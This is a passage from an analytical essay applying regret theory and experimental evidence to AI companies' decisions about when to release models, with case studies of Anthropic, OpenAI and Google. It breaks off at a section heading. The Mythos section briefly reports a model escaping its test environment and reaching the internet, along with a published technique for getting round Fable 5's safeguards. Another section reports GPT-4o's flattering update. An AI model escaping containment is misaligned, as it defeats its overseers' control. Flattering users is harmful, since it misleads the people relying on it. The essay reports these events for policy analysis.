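George and Paul both learned what the other shares would have earned. If they had expected never to find out, they would have anticipated less regret. Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996) tested this in *Consequences of regret aversion* by offering people a choice between a safer and a riskier gamble. Participants knew they would see the result of the gamble they chose, and the experimenters varied whether they would also see the result of the other one. People who were going to see the riskier gamble's result whichever gamble they chose became more likely to choose it, and those who were going to see the safer gamble's result either way became more likely to choose the safer one.

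Both groups were protecting themselves from learning that the other gamble would have paid more. Someone who will see the riskier gamble's result whatever she chooses can regret playing safe, but if she takes the risk she will never learn what the safer gamble would have paid. Zeelenberg and Beattie, in *Consequences of Regret Aversion 2* (1997), found that expected feedback also changed how people invested and how they divided money with another person, and that it could make people take more risk.

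The Dutch Postcode Lottery creates the same situation on a national scale. The winning number is a postcode, so people who didn't buy a ticket can find out from their neighbours that they would have won. *Consequences of regret aversion in real life* describes playing as a possible way to avoid the regret of finding this out.

*Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments with 540 people that separate regret from curiosity, which can also make people prefer a gamble when they will see how it turns out. In the first four, participants repeatedly chose between a sure number of points and a gamble that paid 40 or 60 points with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. They received feedback in some blocks of ten choices but not in others. Feedback multiplied the odds of choosing the gamble by 1.4 to 2.1. When participants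 knew at the start of a block that they would get feedback, the increase appeared on the first choice, before they had seen any results, so they could not have learned it from experience.

When participants saw only the result of the option they chose, feedback raised risk-taking by about the same amount whatever the gamble's chance of paying. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute this to curiosity. When participants saw both results, the increase was larger for gambles that usually paid, as we would expect if people were trying to avoid seeing that they chose the worse option. The feedback did not improve choices. Across the experiments that showed both results, participants chose the option with the higher expected value less often, by about two percentage points.

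Their account of regret differs from Loomes and Sugden's. It gives extra weight to the option that is more often better, regardless of how much better it is. In Case 1 in the previous section, releasing the model is better 95% of the time, so this kind of regret would favour release. In Case 2, releasing is better 2% of the time and waiting 10%, so it would favour waiting. An executive who goes by expected value would make the same choices, while the regret-averse executive makes the opposite ones. The experiments involved small prizes and no rare disasters, so they can't settle which account fits a release decision. They do show that "regret made her cautious" is incomplete as an explanation unless it specifies the kind of regret.

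#### One-sided feedback on a release

A company that waits will see its rival launch, but it never learns what harm its own model would have done. It can regret being beaten without getting the relief of knowing that it prevented an accident. A company that releases its model sees any accident that follows, but doesn't find out whether a rival would have beaten it had it waited. Bidders in auctions and scientists who fear being scooped get similarly one-sided feedback.

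Feedback therefore strengthens both regrets, though probably not equally. A rival's launch is public and has a date, while harm from a model may take years to appear, and investigators may never connect it to the model. In the earlier illustration of regret theory, regret and rejoicing made a gap of 100 count as 165. If an executive expects that nobody will trace the damage to her model, she anticipates neither feeling, and the gap counts as only 100 even though the damage is just as large.

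People can also limit their regret by choosing not to learn how the alternative would have turned out. *Ignorance is Bliss* (2021) classed participants as regret-averse if they took a sure payment and then declined to learn what the rejected gamble would have paid. This test may have missed regret-averse participants whose curiosity was stronger. A company could similarly reduce its regret over causing harm by not investigating how customers misuse its model, but it has no comparable way to avoid hearing about a rival's launch.

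Testing a model further while holding it back partly corrects this imbalance. If engineers find a serious flaw during the delay, the company learns something about the accident it avoided. OpenAI's browser test of Astra had this effect, making the benefit of holding back less hypothetical than usual.

### Personal responsibility

People rarely regret what they could not have affected. When Gilovich and Medvec asked people for their biggest regrets, fewer than 5% of the answers concerned things beyond their control.

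The football experiments tested how much responsibility matters. In one, 75 students rated each coach's responsibility for the second defeat, and his regret, on scales from 1 to 7. After an earlier defeat, they gave the coach who did nothing 5.2 for responsibility and 4.8 for regret, compared with 3.2 and 2.9 for the coach who made changes. After an earlier win, they rated the coach who made changes higher on both. Once Zeelenberg and colleagues took the responsibility ratings into account, the result of the earlier match no longer predicted regret.

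That is fairly good evidence that responsibility connects the two, but the same students gave both ratings within a few minutes, so one answer may have influenced the other. Responsibility also doesn't explain all of the difference in regret. When students had no information about an earlier match, they held the coaches equally responsible, at 4.0 each, but rated the regret of the coach who made changes somewhat higher, at 4.9 against 4.0.

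In an AI company, the thought that most obviously reduces responsibility is that someone else would have released a similar model anyway. If that is true, the gap disappears, as in the example of the hospital attack.

The thought that a rival would have released anyway can also reduce an executive's sense of responsibility when it is only partly true. Suppose the rival would have released an equally dangerous model two months later, with better monitoring. Releasing first then caused two months of avoidable harm, plus some later harm that the better monitoring would have prevented. An executive who tells herself that the technology was coming anyway may feel responsible for none of it. If executives at five companies all reason this way, each may expect little regret from going first, even though the harm would have come later, or not at all, if all five had waited. Some models of races between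 developers make a related assumption, that a catastrophe affects everyone equally, whoever causes it. Anthropic limits the use of the argument that a rival would release anyway by requiring extra approval for cases that rest largely on it.

A company that waits can reason the same way. If a much richer rival was always going to launch first, a shorter delay would have made no difference, and the company has little to regret. Executives who believe launching a few weeks earlier would have won the race will feel much more responsible for losing it.

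How a company makes a decision also affects how much regret the people involved anticipate. A chief executive who decides alone cannot easily shift the responsibility. One who follows an advisory group's recommendation can feel that the decision was partly the group's, while its members can feel that they only gave advice. Sharing a decision could improve it and still reduce the regret that everyone involved anticipates.

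### Whether the choice can be justified

Sugden argued in 1985 that regret includes both seeing that another option would have been better and blaming oneself for the choice. He expected the self-blame to be strongest when the choice had been unreasonable or impossible to defend. In 2002, Terry Connolly and Marcel Zeelenberg developed this idea into decision justification theory, which holds that the two parts can occur separately. A patient who has a bad reaction to a well-tested drug may wish she hadn't taken it without thinking that she chose badly. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely may blame himself although nothing happened.

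This helps to explain the football results. After a 4–0 defeat, changing the team is easy to justify, so a coach who made changes has less reason to blame himself. It also predicts that two releases with the same consequences can cause very different amounts of regret. If a model does damage after release, the executive who released it has a defence if it had passed every test, but not if she overrode her own advisory group. In the second case, she may blame herself even if no accident follows. Waiting is easier to justify after a failed test than on the basis of general unease, so an executive who is only uneasy may release the model because she could not explain a costly delay.

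Who the justification is for also seems to matter. Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, studied a common error in which people become more likely to choose an option when someone adds a clearly inferior version of it to the list. Prompting participants to think about later regret reduced the error. Telling them that they would have to explain their choice to others did not reduce it and may have made it worse. An audience may accept a weak reason such as "It was better than the other one." A replication in 2020 was only partly successful.

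This distinction matters for the previous section's example of the manager who adds an expensive retraining plan to the list to change the decision. Asking the chief executive how she would feel about the choice in a year might offer some protection against this tactic, but requiring her to defend it to a committee might not if the committee would accept a comparison with a bad alternative.

Documents such as safety cases give an executive reasons she can later cite to defend her decision. Good reasons make an accident less likely and less painful to look back on. A weak argument that looks thorough could reduce her anticipated regret almost as much without making an accident less likely.

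### Wrong forecasts of regret

People can mispredict how much regret they will feel. Most people expect to feel worse after missing a train by a minute than by an hour, because success is easier to imagine after a near miss. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004), in *Looking forward to looking backward*, compared such expectations with what people later reported. In one study, students overestimated how much more regret they would feel after nearly winning a contest than after clearly losing it. In three others, subway passengers made the same error about narrowly and clearly missing a train. Passengers who had actually missed their train narrowly reported no more regret than those who had missed it by a wide margin.

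A proposed explanation is that people are good at avoiding self-blame but don't foresee this when they predict their regret. The finding concerns the extra regret of a near miss, though writers sometimes cite it as showing that people generally expect more regret than they later feel.

Other results are mixed. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (2007), Nick Sevdalis and Nigel Harvey compared the regret and rejoicing people predicted with what they later felt. People who unexpectedly failed in a negotiation after making reasonably high offers felt less regret than they had predicted. Students who received higher marks than they expected felt less rejoicing than they had predicted but marginally more regret. Sevdalis and Harvey nevertheless conclude that people making decisions should discount the regret and rejoicing they expect.

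A launch race offers many chances for a near miss. An executive may dread losing to a rival by a week far more than losing by six months, and rush a release to avoid the narrow loss, even though the two defeats might feel much the same a year later. She may also overestimate how much more she would regret an accident if it happened the week before better safeguards were ready. But it is much less certain that people would recover from a fatal accident as easily as from missing a train.

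If a decision-maker overestimates how long her regret would last, she should discount only the regret, not the harm to others. If she expects an accident to cost other people $12 billion and to cause her years of regret, learning that the regret would last three months is no reason to reduce the $12 billion. In regret theory, she should reduce R, the adjustment for regret and rejoicing, and leave the outcomes a and b unchanged.

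The table applies each finding to the two regrets.

| Factor | Regret at being beaten | Regret at causing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Action and inaction | Heavier if releasing on schedule is normal, or if an earlier delay cost the company customers | Heavier if releasing is a departure from normal, or if an earlier release did damage |
| Expected feedback | Heavier, because a rival's launch is public | Heavier for an accident people can trace to the model, lighter for harm they can't |
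| Personal responsibility | Lighter if a richer rival was bound to launch first | Lighter if executives believe that others would have released the same thing, even when this is only partly true |
| Justification | Lighter if a failed test was the reason for waiting | Lighter if the model passed its tests, heavier if an executive overrode a warning |
| Misprediction | Executives may overestimate the extra regret of losing narrowly | They may overestimate the extra regret of an accident they nearly prevented |

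## Regret at being beaten

A company can regret being beaten only if it waits and a rival ships first. The size of the regret depends on how much better off the company would have been in that situation if it had released. In Case 1 the difference was 10. But releasing was still better by 2 when no rival shipped, because a three-month delay loses some sales anyway, so the rival accounts for only 8 of the 10. In Case 2 the delay made no difference unless the rival took the market, so the rival accounts for the full 200.

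A company beaten by a rival suffers a real loss, because customers sign up with the rival and stay there, and their money pays for the rival's next model. The company may also feel regret at losing, but that feeling does not belong in an expected-value calculation.

Much of the company's real loss is somebody else's gain. If a hospital buys an equally good model from a rival, the company loses a contract, but the public loses almost nothing.

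A company may also lose influence over how its rivals behave, which could matter to the public if it is more careful than they are. But influence does not always require launching first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025 that Anthropic was the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy and that the others followed within months. Anthropic published that policy in September 2023, after OpenAI had beaten it to the first widely used chatbot.

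### What second place costs

An AI company can't rerun a launch to find out what it lost by coming second. But structural biologists, who race to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, keep records good enough to measure that loss. Before they publish a result, they upload it to a shared database, which keeps it hidden for some months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 cases between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had uploaded the same structure before either could see the other's work. The team whose result came out second had been "scooped".

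Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning papers, or about 44% of the citations the two earned together. Hill and Stein then asked about 820 structural biologists to imagine finishing a very promising project and to estimate how likely they were to be scooped and how much they would lose if they were. The last column of the table covers the real races most like the one in the survey.

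| | Scientists' estimate | All data | Most comparable races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing if scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, relative to the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The errors multiply, so a scientist who believes she has a 27% chance of losing 59% of her citations expects to lose about 16% on average, whereas the comparable races imply about 1%. Some of the scientists may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap than two teams solving the same protein, which would explain part of the difference in the first row, but not why they expected to lose so much once scooped.

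The citation penalty grew with the delay. Papers that came out within a month of each other had about the same number of citations, while those that came out eight months later had about half as many as the winner. Teams partly choose how long to take after losing, so the delay may not be the whole cause. The near misses that people dread most therefore led to the smallest loss of citations. The losing scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations, and newcomers' later work received 34% fewer.

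AI companies might lose less than this when they are beaten, because a second chatbot can be better than the first, whereas a protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on it adds little. But they might lose more, because a business that has built its software around one company's model has to spend money to switch, whereas a reader can easily cite both papers. Experienced professionals, asked about their own field, greatly overestimated how likely they were to be beaten and how much they would lose, and this finding is more useful for a release decision than the size of the loss.

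The fear of being scooped also affects the work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a companion article, compared proteins that promised many citations with proteins that promised few. Scientists finished the promising ones more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the database and who had less reason to care about publishing first, which suggests that promising proteins being harder to solve is not the whole explanation. In a survey experiment, researchers in several fields who were told to imagine more competition expected to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

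Later teams usually repaired the poor structures, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. A company can also repair a rushed model, but that doesn't help people the first version has already harmed.

### Bidding so as not to lose

Overestimating a loss is different from feeling regret about it. Experimenters can test for regret in auctions by changing what the losers find out without changing what anyone can win.

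In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each person submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. A lower bid leaves more profit if it wins but is less likely to win. Filiz and Ozbay ran such auctions with 96 students in New York, in groups of four (*Auctions with Anticipated Regret*, 2006, a working version of an article published in 2007). They told some students beforehand that losers would learn the winning bid. A student who valued the object at $80, bid $60 and then learned that it had sold for $65 would know that she could have made a profit by bidding more. Other students were told that winners would learn the second-highest bid, and so might find out that they had paid more than they needed to. A third group was told that they would learn only whether they had won.

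Students who expected to learn only whether they had won bid 79% of the object's value on average. The average was 87% among those who expected to see the winning bid if they lost. Expecting to see the second-highest bid made no significant difference. The students' forecasts of their regret fit this pattern. On a scale from 1 to 9, they expected regret of 6.2 at losing when they could have afforded to win, and 2.7 at having overpaid.

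Filiz and Ozbay also worked out how strong the regret would have to be. If each dollar of missed profit hurts a losing bidder as much as losing α dollars, then with four bidders whose values are spread evenly, the best bid is a fraction (3 + 3α)/(4 + 3α) of the bidder's own value. The fraction is 75% without regret (α = 0), and a fraction of 87% implies an α of about 1.2. A bidder with that α who values the object at $80 offers about $70 instead of $60, which halves her profit if she wins.

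A company that releases early makes a similar trade, giving up testing time for a better chance of winning. But the experiment's result did not hold up. In *Does feedback really matter in one-shot first-price auctions?*, Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček (2015) tested 624 people in Prague with four procedures, one of which copied the original, and found that what people expected to learn had no systematic effect on their bids. The sample was large enough that an effect of the original size would very probably have shown up.

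The results differ when people bid repeatedly. Katuščák and colleagues review several experiments in which bidders who saw the winning bid after each round bid more in later rounds, although most of those experiments found no difference in the first. People seem to need to lose a few times before the information affects them. They may be learning how others bid, or reacting to regret about the last round rather than anticipating regret about the next. Repeated auctions are more like the AI industry than one-time auctions are, because the same few companies watch one another's launches several times a year.

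### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, far more than the rounds usually paid.

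At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in every round therefore had only a 10% chance of keeping her winnings.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They also predicted that people who were generally more willing to take risks, as measured by a separate choice among gambles, would play less safely. Neither prediction held. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups in simple comparisons (one caption in the paper reverses this). But the level of risk had no significant effect in regressions on 2,888 decisions that 338 participants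 made after the first round.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In one of the simpler regressions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high right after the rival chose Unsafe as right after the rival chose Safe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Players who were behind were significantly more likely to choose Unsafe in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048), but not in the other (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only after a round in which both players chose Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

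These results are exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their predictions had failed, and they caution against reading them as causal, because earlier events in a race influence both players' next moves. The link with the rival's last move narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in the form of regression they had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

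The experiment did not measure regret, and the payoffs make the simplest regret explanation doubtful. A player who chose Safe gave up 1.4 units and half a step in that round whether or not the rival had been safe, yet people responded to what the rival had done. They may have feared losing the 100 units, wanted to retaliate, or taken the rival's choice as a sign that Unsafe was normal. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved alone. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a real accident would do much of its harm to other people.

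### How a first-mover advantage brings release forward

Companies can rush each other even when nobody feels regret. Economists call this preemption, which means moving early because a rival might otherwise move first. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, applies the idea to two AI companies. In the paper, each company's model improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a sale next year is worth less than a sale today. The company that releases first gets more than half the market, and the other gets the rest.

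A company without a rival would keep developing until further improvement no longer made up for the delay. Call that date T. With two companies, T is unstable. If both plan to release then, either can go a week earlier, lose almost nothing in quality and take the larger share. The other company can see this and plans to go a week before that. The dates keep moving forward until the model is so poor that a company would rather let its rival go first and follow later with a better one. If V(t) is the discounted value of the whole market for a model released at date t, and s is the first company's share, this happens when

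s · V(t) = (1 − s) · V(T)

The left side is the value of leading at date t, and the right side is the value of following at leisure.

The table uses Qi's example functions with invented rates. Each year of development closes about 63% of the remaining gap to a perfect model, and a year's delay cuts the value of sales by about a tenth. The two market shares come from the protein races, where winners received about 56% of the citations but the scientists in the survey expected them to get about 71%.

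| Situation | First release | Quality (perfect = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best date for the public | 32 months | 93% |
| One company without a rival | 29 months | 91% |
| Two companies, first gets 56% of the market | 12 months | 62% |
| Two companies, first gets 71% of the market | 4 months | 30% |

The best release date for the public is later than T because a poor model harms the public, and the company ignores that harm. The figure assumes that the worst possible model would do as much harm as a perfect one would be worth. With these numbers, ignoring the harm brings the release forward by only three months, while competition brings it forward by seventeen or more. The last two rows differ only in what the companies believe about the prize. If two companies overestimated the advantage of being first by as much as the biologists did, they would release eight months earlier than the true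 advantage justified.

Qi's paper describes both companies as releasing at the early date, but on its own payoffs the second company would do better to wait. It also assumes that a better model is always safer. But more development time often makes a model more capable and therefore more dangerous, as it did with Astra's hacking skills, and it only helps safety if the company spends it on safeguards.

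Still, the basic mechanism is old and well understood, and it would lead even executives who cared only about expected profit to hurry. Regret aversion could make them launch even earlier, but an outsider could not tell from a hurried launch alone whether it had played a part.

### Companies that waited, and companies that hurried

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed it by "roughly six months" because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture. *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that he called the decision "very commercially expensive" on a podcast in February 2026. He said Anthropic had lost the lead in consumer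 AI because of it, but "probably the world gained a few months".

The dates roughly support Amodei's account. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, so if the delay lasted six months, only the first two or three months came before ChatGPT. Amodei says that once ChatGPT was out, the race had begun and Anthropic could release its own model. He had worried that Claude would set off a race, and that possible regret disappeared when another company started one first. A company can hold back a model for this reason only until a rival releases one.

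Amodei describes a large loss from being beaten but does not say he would now choose differently. However, he was speaking years later about a decision that reflects well on his company. Nobody knows whether an early Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT, and Amodei says only that Anthropic "arguably" had the opportunity.

Google also had a chatbot before ChatGPT. The company presented its conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not open it to the general public. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers told staff that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because people trusted its answers. Within weeks, *The New York Times* reported that they had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for it contained a factual error about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent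 company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to users in March.

At Stanford in December 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company had invested too little in the technology and had been too scared to show chatbots to people because they say foolish things. He was expressing regret at being beaten, and he has a great deal of influence over what Google does next. The football experiments would lead us to expect this regret, since an earlier loss from holding back makes holding back again harder to defend.

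But the loss was not permanent. By December 2025 Google's Gemini had passed ChatGPT on important benchmarks. Qi recounts that this time Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and moved staff from planned products to the response. An executive in 2022 who imagined losing the market for good, as in Case 2, would have pictured a much larger gap than Google turned out to face.

Reports of shortened testing point more directly to a trade-off between speed and safety. OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that staff had been under pressure to finish the safety tests in about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In December 2025, after Altman's code red, *The Verge* reported that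 OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2's release forward from later in the month. The company said it had been working on the model for many months.

Anthropic has also had to weigh the two regrets quickly. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, days after senior safety staff warned Amodei that without the right safeguards the model might help someone make a biological weapon, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, which describes him as already under growing pressure at the time. In March he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the model had not yet reached the level at which the company's policy required stronger protections, but was getting close.

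Launch dates alone are poor evidence that one company reacted to another. If three companies each released a major model every two months on average, at random times, about one launch in five would come within a week after a rival's by chance. The reports about GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are better evidence because they describe what happened inside the company, but they rely largely on unnamed sources. They also describe deadlines and competition, and a company that only calculated its profits would respond to those too.

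### When the rival is not close

All of this assumes that a rival might ship first. That assumption was wrong for most of the best-known technological race of the twentieth century. The essay *Are you really in a race?* retells the story of that race as a warning to people who work on AI.

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what people would do with it. After German scientists split the atom, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, urging him to support work on a bomb before Germany built one. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941, and at its peak it used 0.4% of US economic output.

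In June 1942 Germany decided against a full atomic bomb programme. Its physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans did not know this and kept racing to build a bomb for almost three more years. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, their original reason for building it was gone. That July, Szilárd and about seventy other scientists signed a petition asking the United States to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August. Einstein later called his part in starting the project the greatest mistake of his life.

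The scientists' fear was reasonable in 1939. If Germany had been the only country with the bomb, the difference between having built one and having waited would have been enormous, so even a small chance of that could justify the work. The later mistake was not finding out how far the Germans had got. A report that Germany had probably given up would matter to someone using expected value or regret theory, but not to a planner using minimax regret, which ignores probabilities.

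The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when its intelligence services predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, was so sure of the danger that he did not join the company's generous pension plan. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty.

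The essay argues that fear of Germany led to nuclear weapons perhaps a decade earlier, but this is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. It also picks cases in which the rival was further from success than people thought, though it acknowledges errors in the other direction. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build a bomb, and it took four, with much help from spies.

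AI companies have better evidence than Szilárd had that their rivals exist, since those rivals release models every few months. But they usually don't know how close a particular model is to release, and they hear about it from people with reasons to exaggerate, including the rival's own executives.

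## Regret at causing harm

A company can regret causing harm only if it releases a model that then does damage. The regret depends on how much better things would have gone, in that same state, if the company had waited, so it can be small even after a terrible accident if waiting would have done little to reduce the damage. Suppose an accident does damage worth 110 and the company earns 10 from early sales. If three more months of testing would have prevented all the damage, the gap between waiting and releasing is 100, as in Case 1. If testing would only have halved the damage, the gap is 110 − 55 − 10 = 45.

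The table repeats Case 1 with the same probabilities and three versions of the accident. In the last version, the company notices the problem quickly and withdraws the model after damage of 5 and sales of 1.

| If the model is flawed | Gap | Total expected value | Regret sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing would have prevented all the damage | −100 | +0.9 | −32.9 |
| Testing would have halved the damage | −45 | +3.7 | +2.0 |
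| The company withdraws the model quickly | −4 | +5.7 | +16.7 |

An executive who goes by expected value releases the model in every version, while the regret-averse executive waits only in the first. Her decision therefore depends as much on her beliefs about the extra testing as on her beliefs about the model. If she doubts that three more months would find anything, she expects little regret from releasing, however dangerous the model may be. That doubt is sometimes reasonable, but an imminent launch also gives her a motive to hold it.

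### Undoing the harm and tracing it

The gap of 4 is 1/25 of the gap of 100, but with Q(x) = x^1.5 it counts for only 1/125 as much. Being able to withdraw a model after release therefore matters even more to a regret-averse executive than to one who maximizes expected value.

Publishing weights is the clearest case of an irreversible release. In July 2025, a week before OpenAI was due to publish a model's weights, Altman postponed the release for more safety tests. It was the second delay that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote, in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Before OpenAI published the weights on August 5, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous in biology and hacking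 as they could make it, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's High threshold. The test imitated what an outsider could do to the model after release, when OpenAI could no longer respond.

Publishing weights also makes harm harder to trace. A developer that hosts its own model can record which account made each request, but it usually can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Executives probably expect to feel less regret over harm that nobody will trace to them, so an executive guided by anticipated regret alone could worry less about publishing weights, even though it is the more dangerous kind of release.

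### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-2, an early language model that could write several paragraphs of passable prose. The company announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

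Publishing a model in stages limits how much a company can regret about each release. If criminals had taken up the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI could have stopped there. But this method works only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. After that, people could use the copy to do most of the harm that OpenAI was trying to prevent by waiting.

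In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2. Misuse would have been hard to find, because people can't tell from a fake review which program wrote it. The lack of evidence is therefore only weak support for the view that the nine-month wait was excessive, though some researchers had accused the company from the start of exaggerating the danger.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 without stages of this kind. At an event in New Delhi in June 2023, Altman said he lost the most sleep over the hypothetical idea that "we already have done something really bad by launching ChatGPT". He was describing possible regret over a decision made a little over six months earlier, whose worst consequences, if any, had not yet appeared. OpenAI could not have undone the launch, because several rivals had released chatbots by then. It later released stronger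 models, so even a sincere worry like this does not necessarily slow a company down.

### The flattering update

A smaller mistake had a more visible effect on OpenAI's rules. On April 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

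The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One rewarded the model in training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The standard tests before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. Some of its expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said the behaviour felt slightly off. Managers had to weigh this impression against the favourable results, and they decided to launch. The company later wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

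Users noticed the flattery within days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. The company could reverse the update almost completely, but it could not undo decisions people had already made on the flattering version's advice.

OpenAI then changed how it approves launches, promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and even if user tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for flattery and let volunteers try some models earlier.

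This is about as close as the public record comes to showing regret leading to a rule. OpenAI said it would have been better to withhold the update on the testers' word, an option it had rejected. It then wrote a rule under which the same evidence would lead it to withhold the update. The rule also gives a manager who delays a launch because three testers felt uneasy a policy to cite, where before she would have had to explain why she had ignored the data. However, the company's embarrassment was public, so fear of blame, rather than regret, could have produced the rule.

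### Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos was dangerous because it could find software flaws without human guidance. During internal testing it found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some that had survived decades of human review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. In one test, an early version escaped from its closed environment, gained access to the internet and emailed the supervising researcher to report that it had succeeded.

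| Date in 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic has its first Mythos-class models |
| April 7 | About 50 vetted cybersecurity partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing |
| June 9 | The general public, as Claude Fable 5, a version that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
| June 12 | Nobody outside the company, after a US government order |

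A general release in February would have given attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day. Attackers need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, write repairs and persuade people to install them. The limited release gave defenders a head start of about nine weeks. Criminals could no longer use the flaws repaired in that time when June came, so the wait reduced the harm that even a badly protected release would have done. It also gave Anthropic time to build stronger safeguards.

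*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports an October post in which Amodei described what Anthropic had lost by delaying Mythos. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a row over a leaked AI safety bill. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. They included the Mythos delay, the company's role in the Californian AI safety law SB 53, and strict biological safeguards, which he said rivals sometimes used as a selling point against Anthropic. Anthropic had also turned away firms under Chinese control. Amodei was proud of the record, though he conceded that the company could have handled some of the criticism better.

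His claim about the lead is plausible, since four months is a long time in an industry where the main companies release models every few weeks. But only Anthropic knew how good Mythos was in February, and nobody outside the company can say how many customers it would have won. Anthropic also kept at least some of its lead despite the delay. The Next Web reported that Fable 5 topped every major benchmark when it came out and briefly made Anthropic the clear leader in publicly available models. The company had given up sales, but no rival had beaten it to a model of that quality. In the terms of Case 1, it was in the state where waiting loses 2, not 10.

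It is harder to judge how much harm the delay prevented. In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If that is right, Anthropic could have kept this level of skill scarce for at most about eight months from February, and its delay lasted roughly half that time. If it had waited until October, the last months of delay would have protected fewer people, because attackers would soon have had a similar tool.

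Anthropic also withdrew two models after a government order. On June 10 someone published a technique that allegedly got round Fable 5's safeguards. Two days later the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign-born employees, and the company disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Anthropic said that the technique had revealed only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities". If so, the flaw did the public almost no harm, but the company temporarily lost all sales of its best models. An executive planning a release has to include such a loss among the possible states of the world. The prospect may make her more cautious, but she would be trying to protect her company rather than the public.

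### GPT-6.1 Astra

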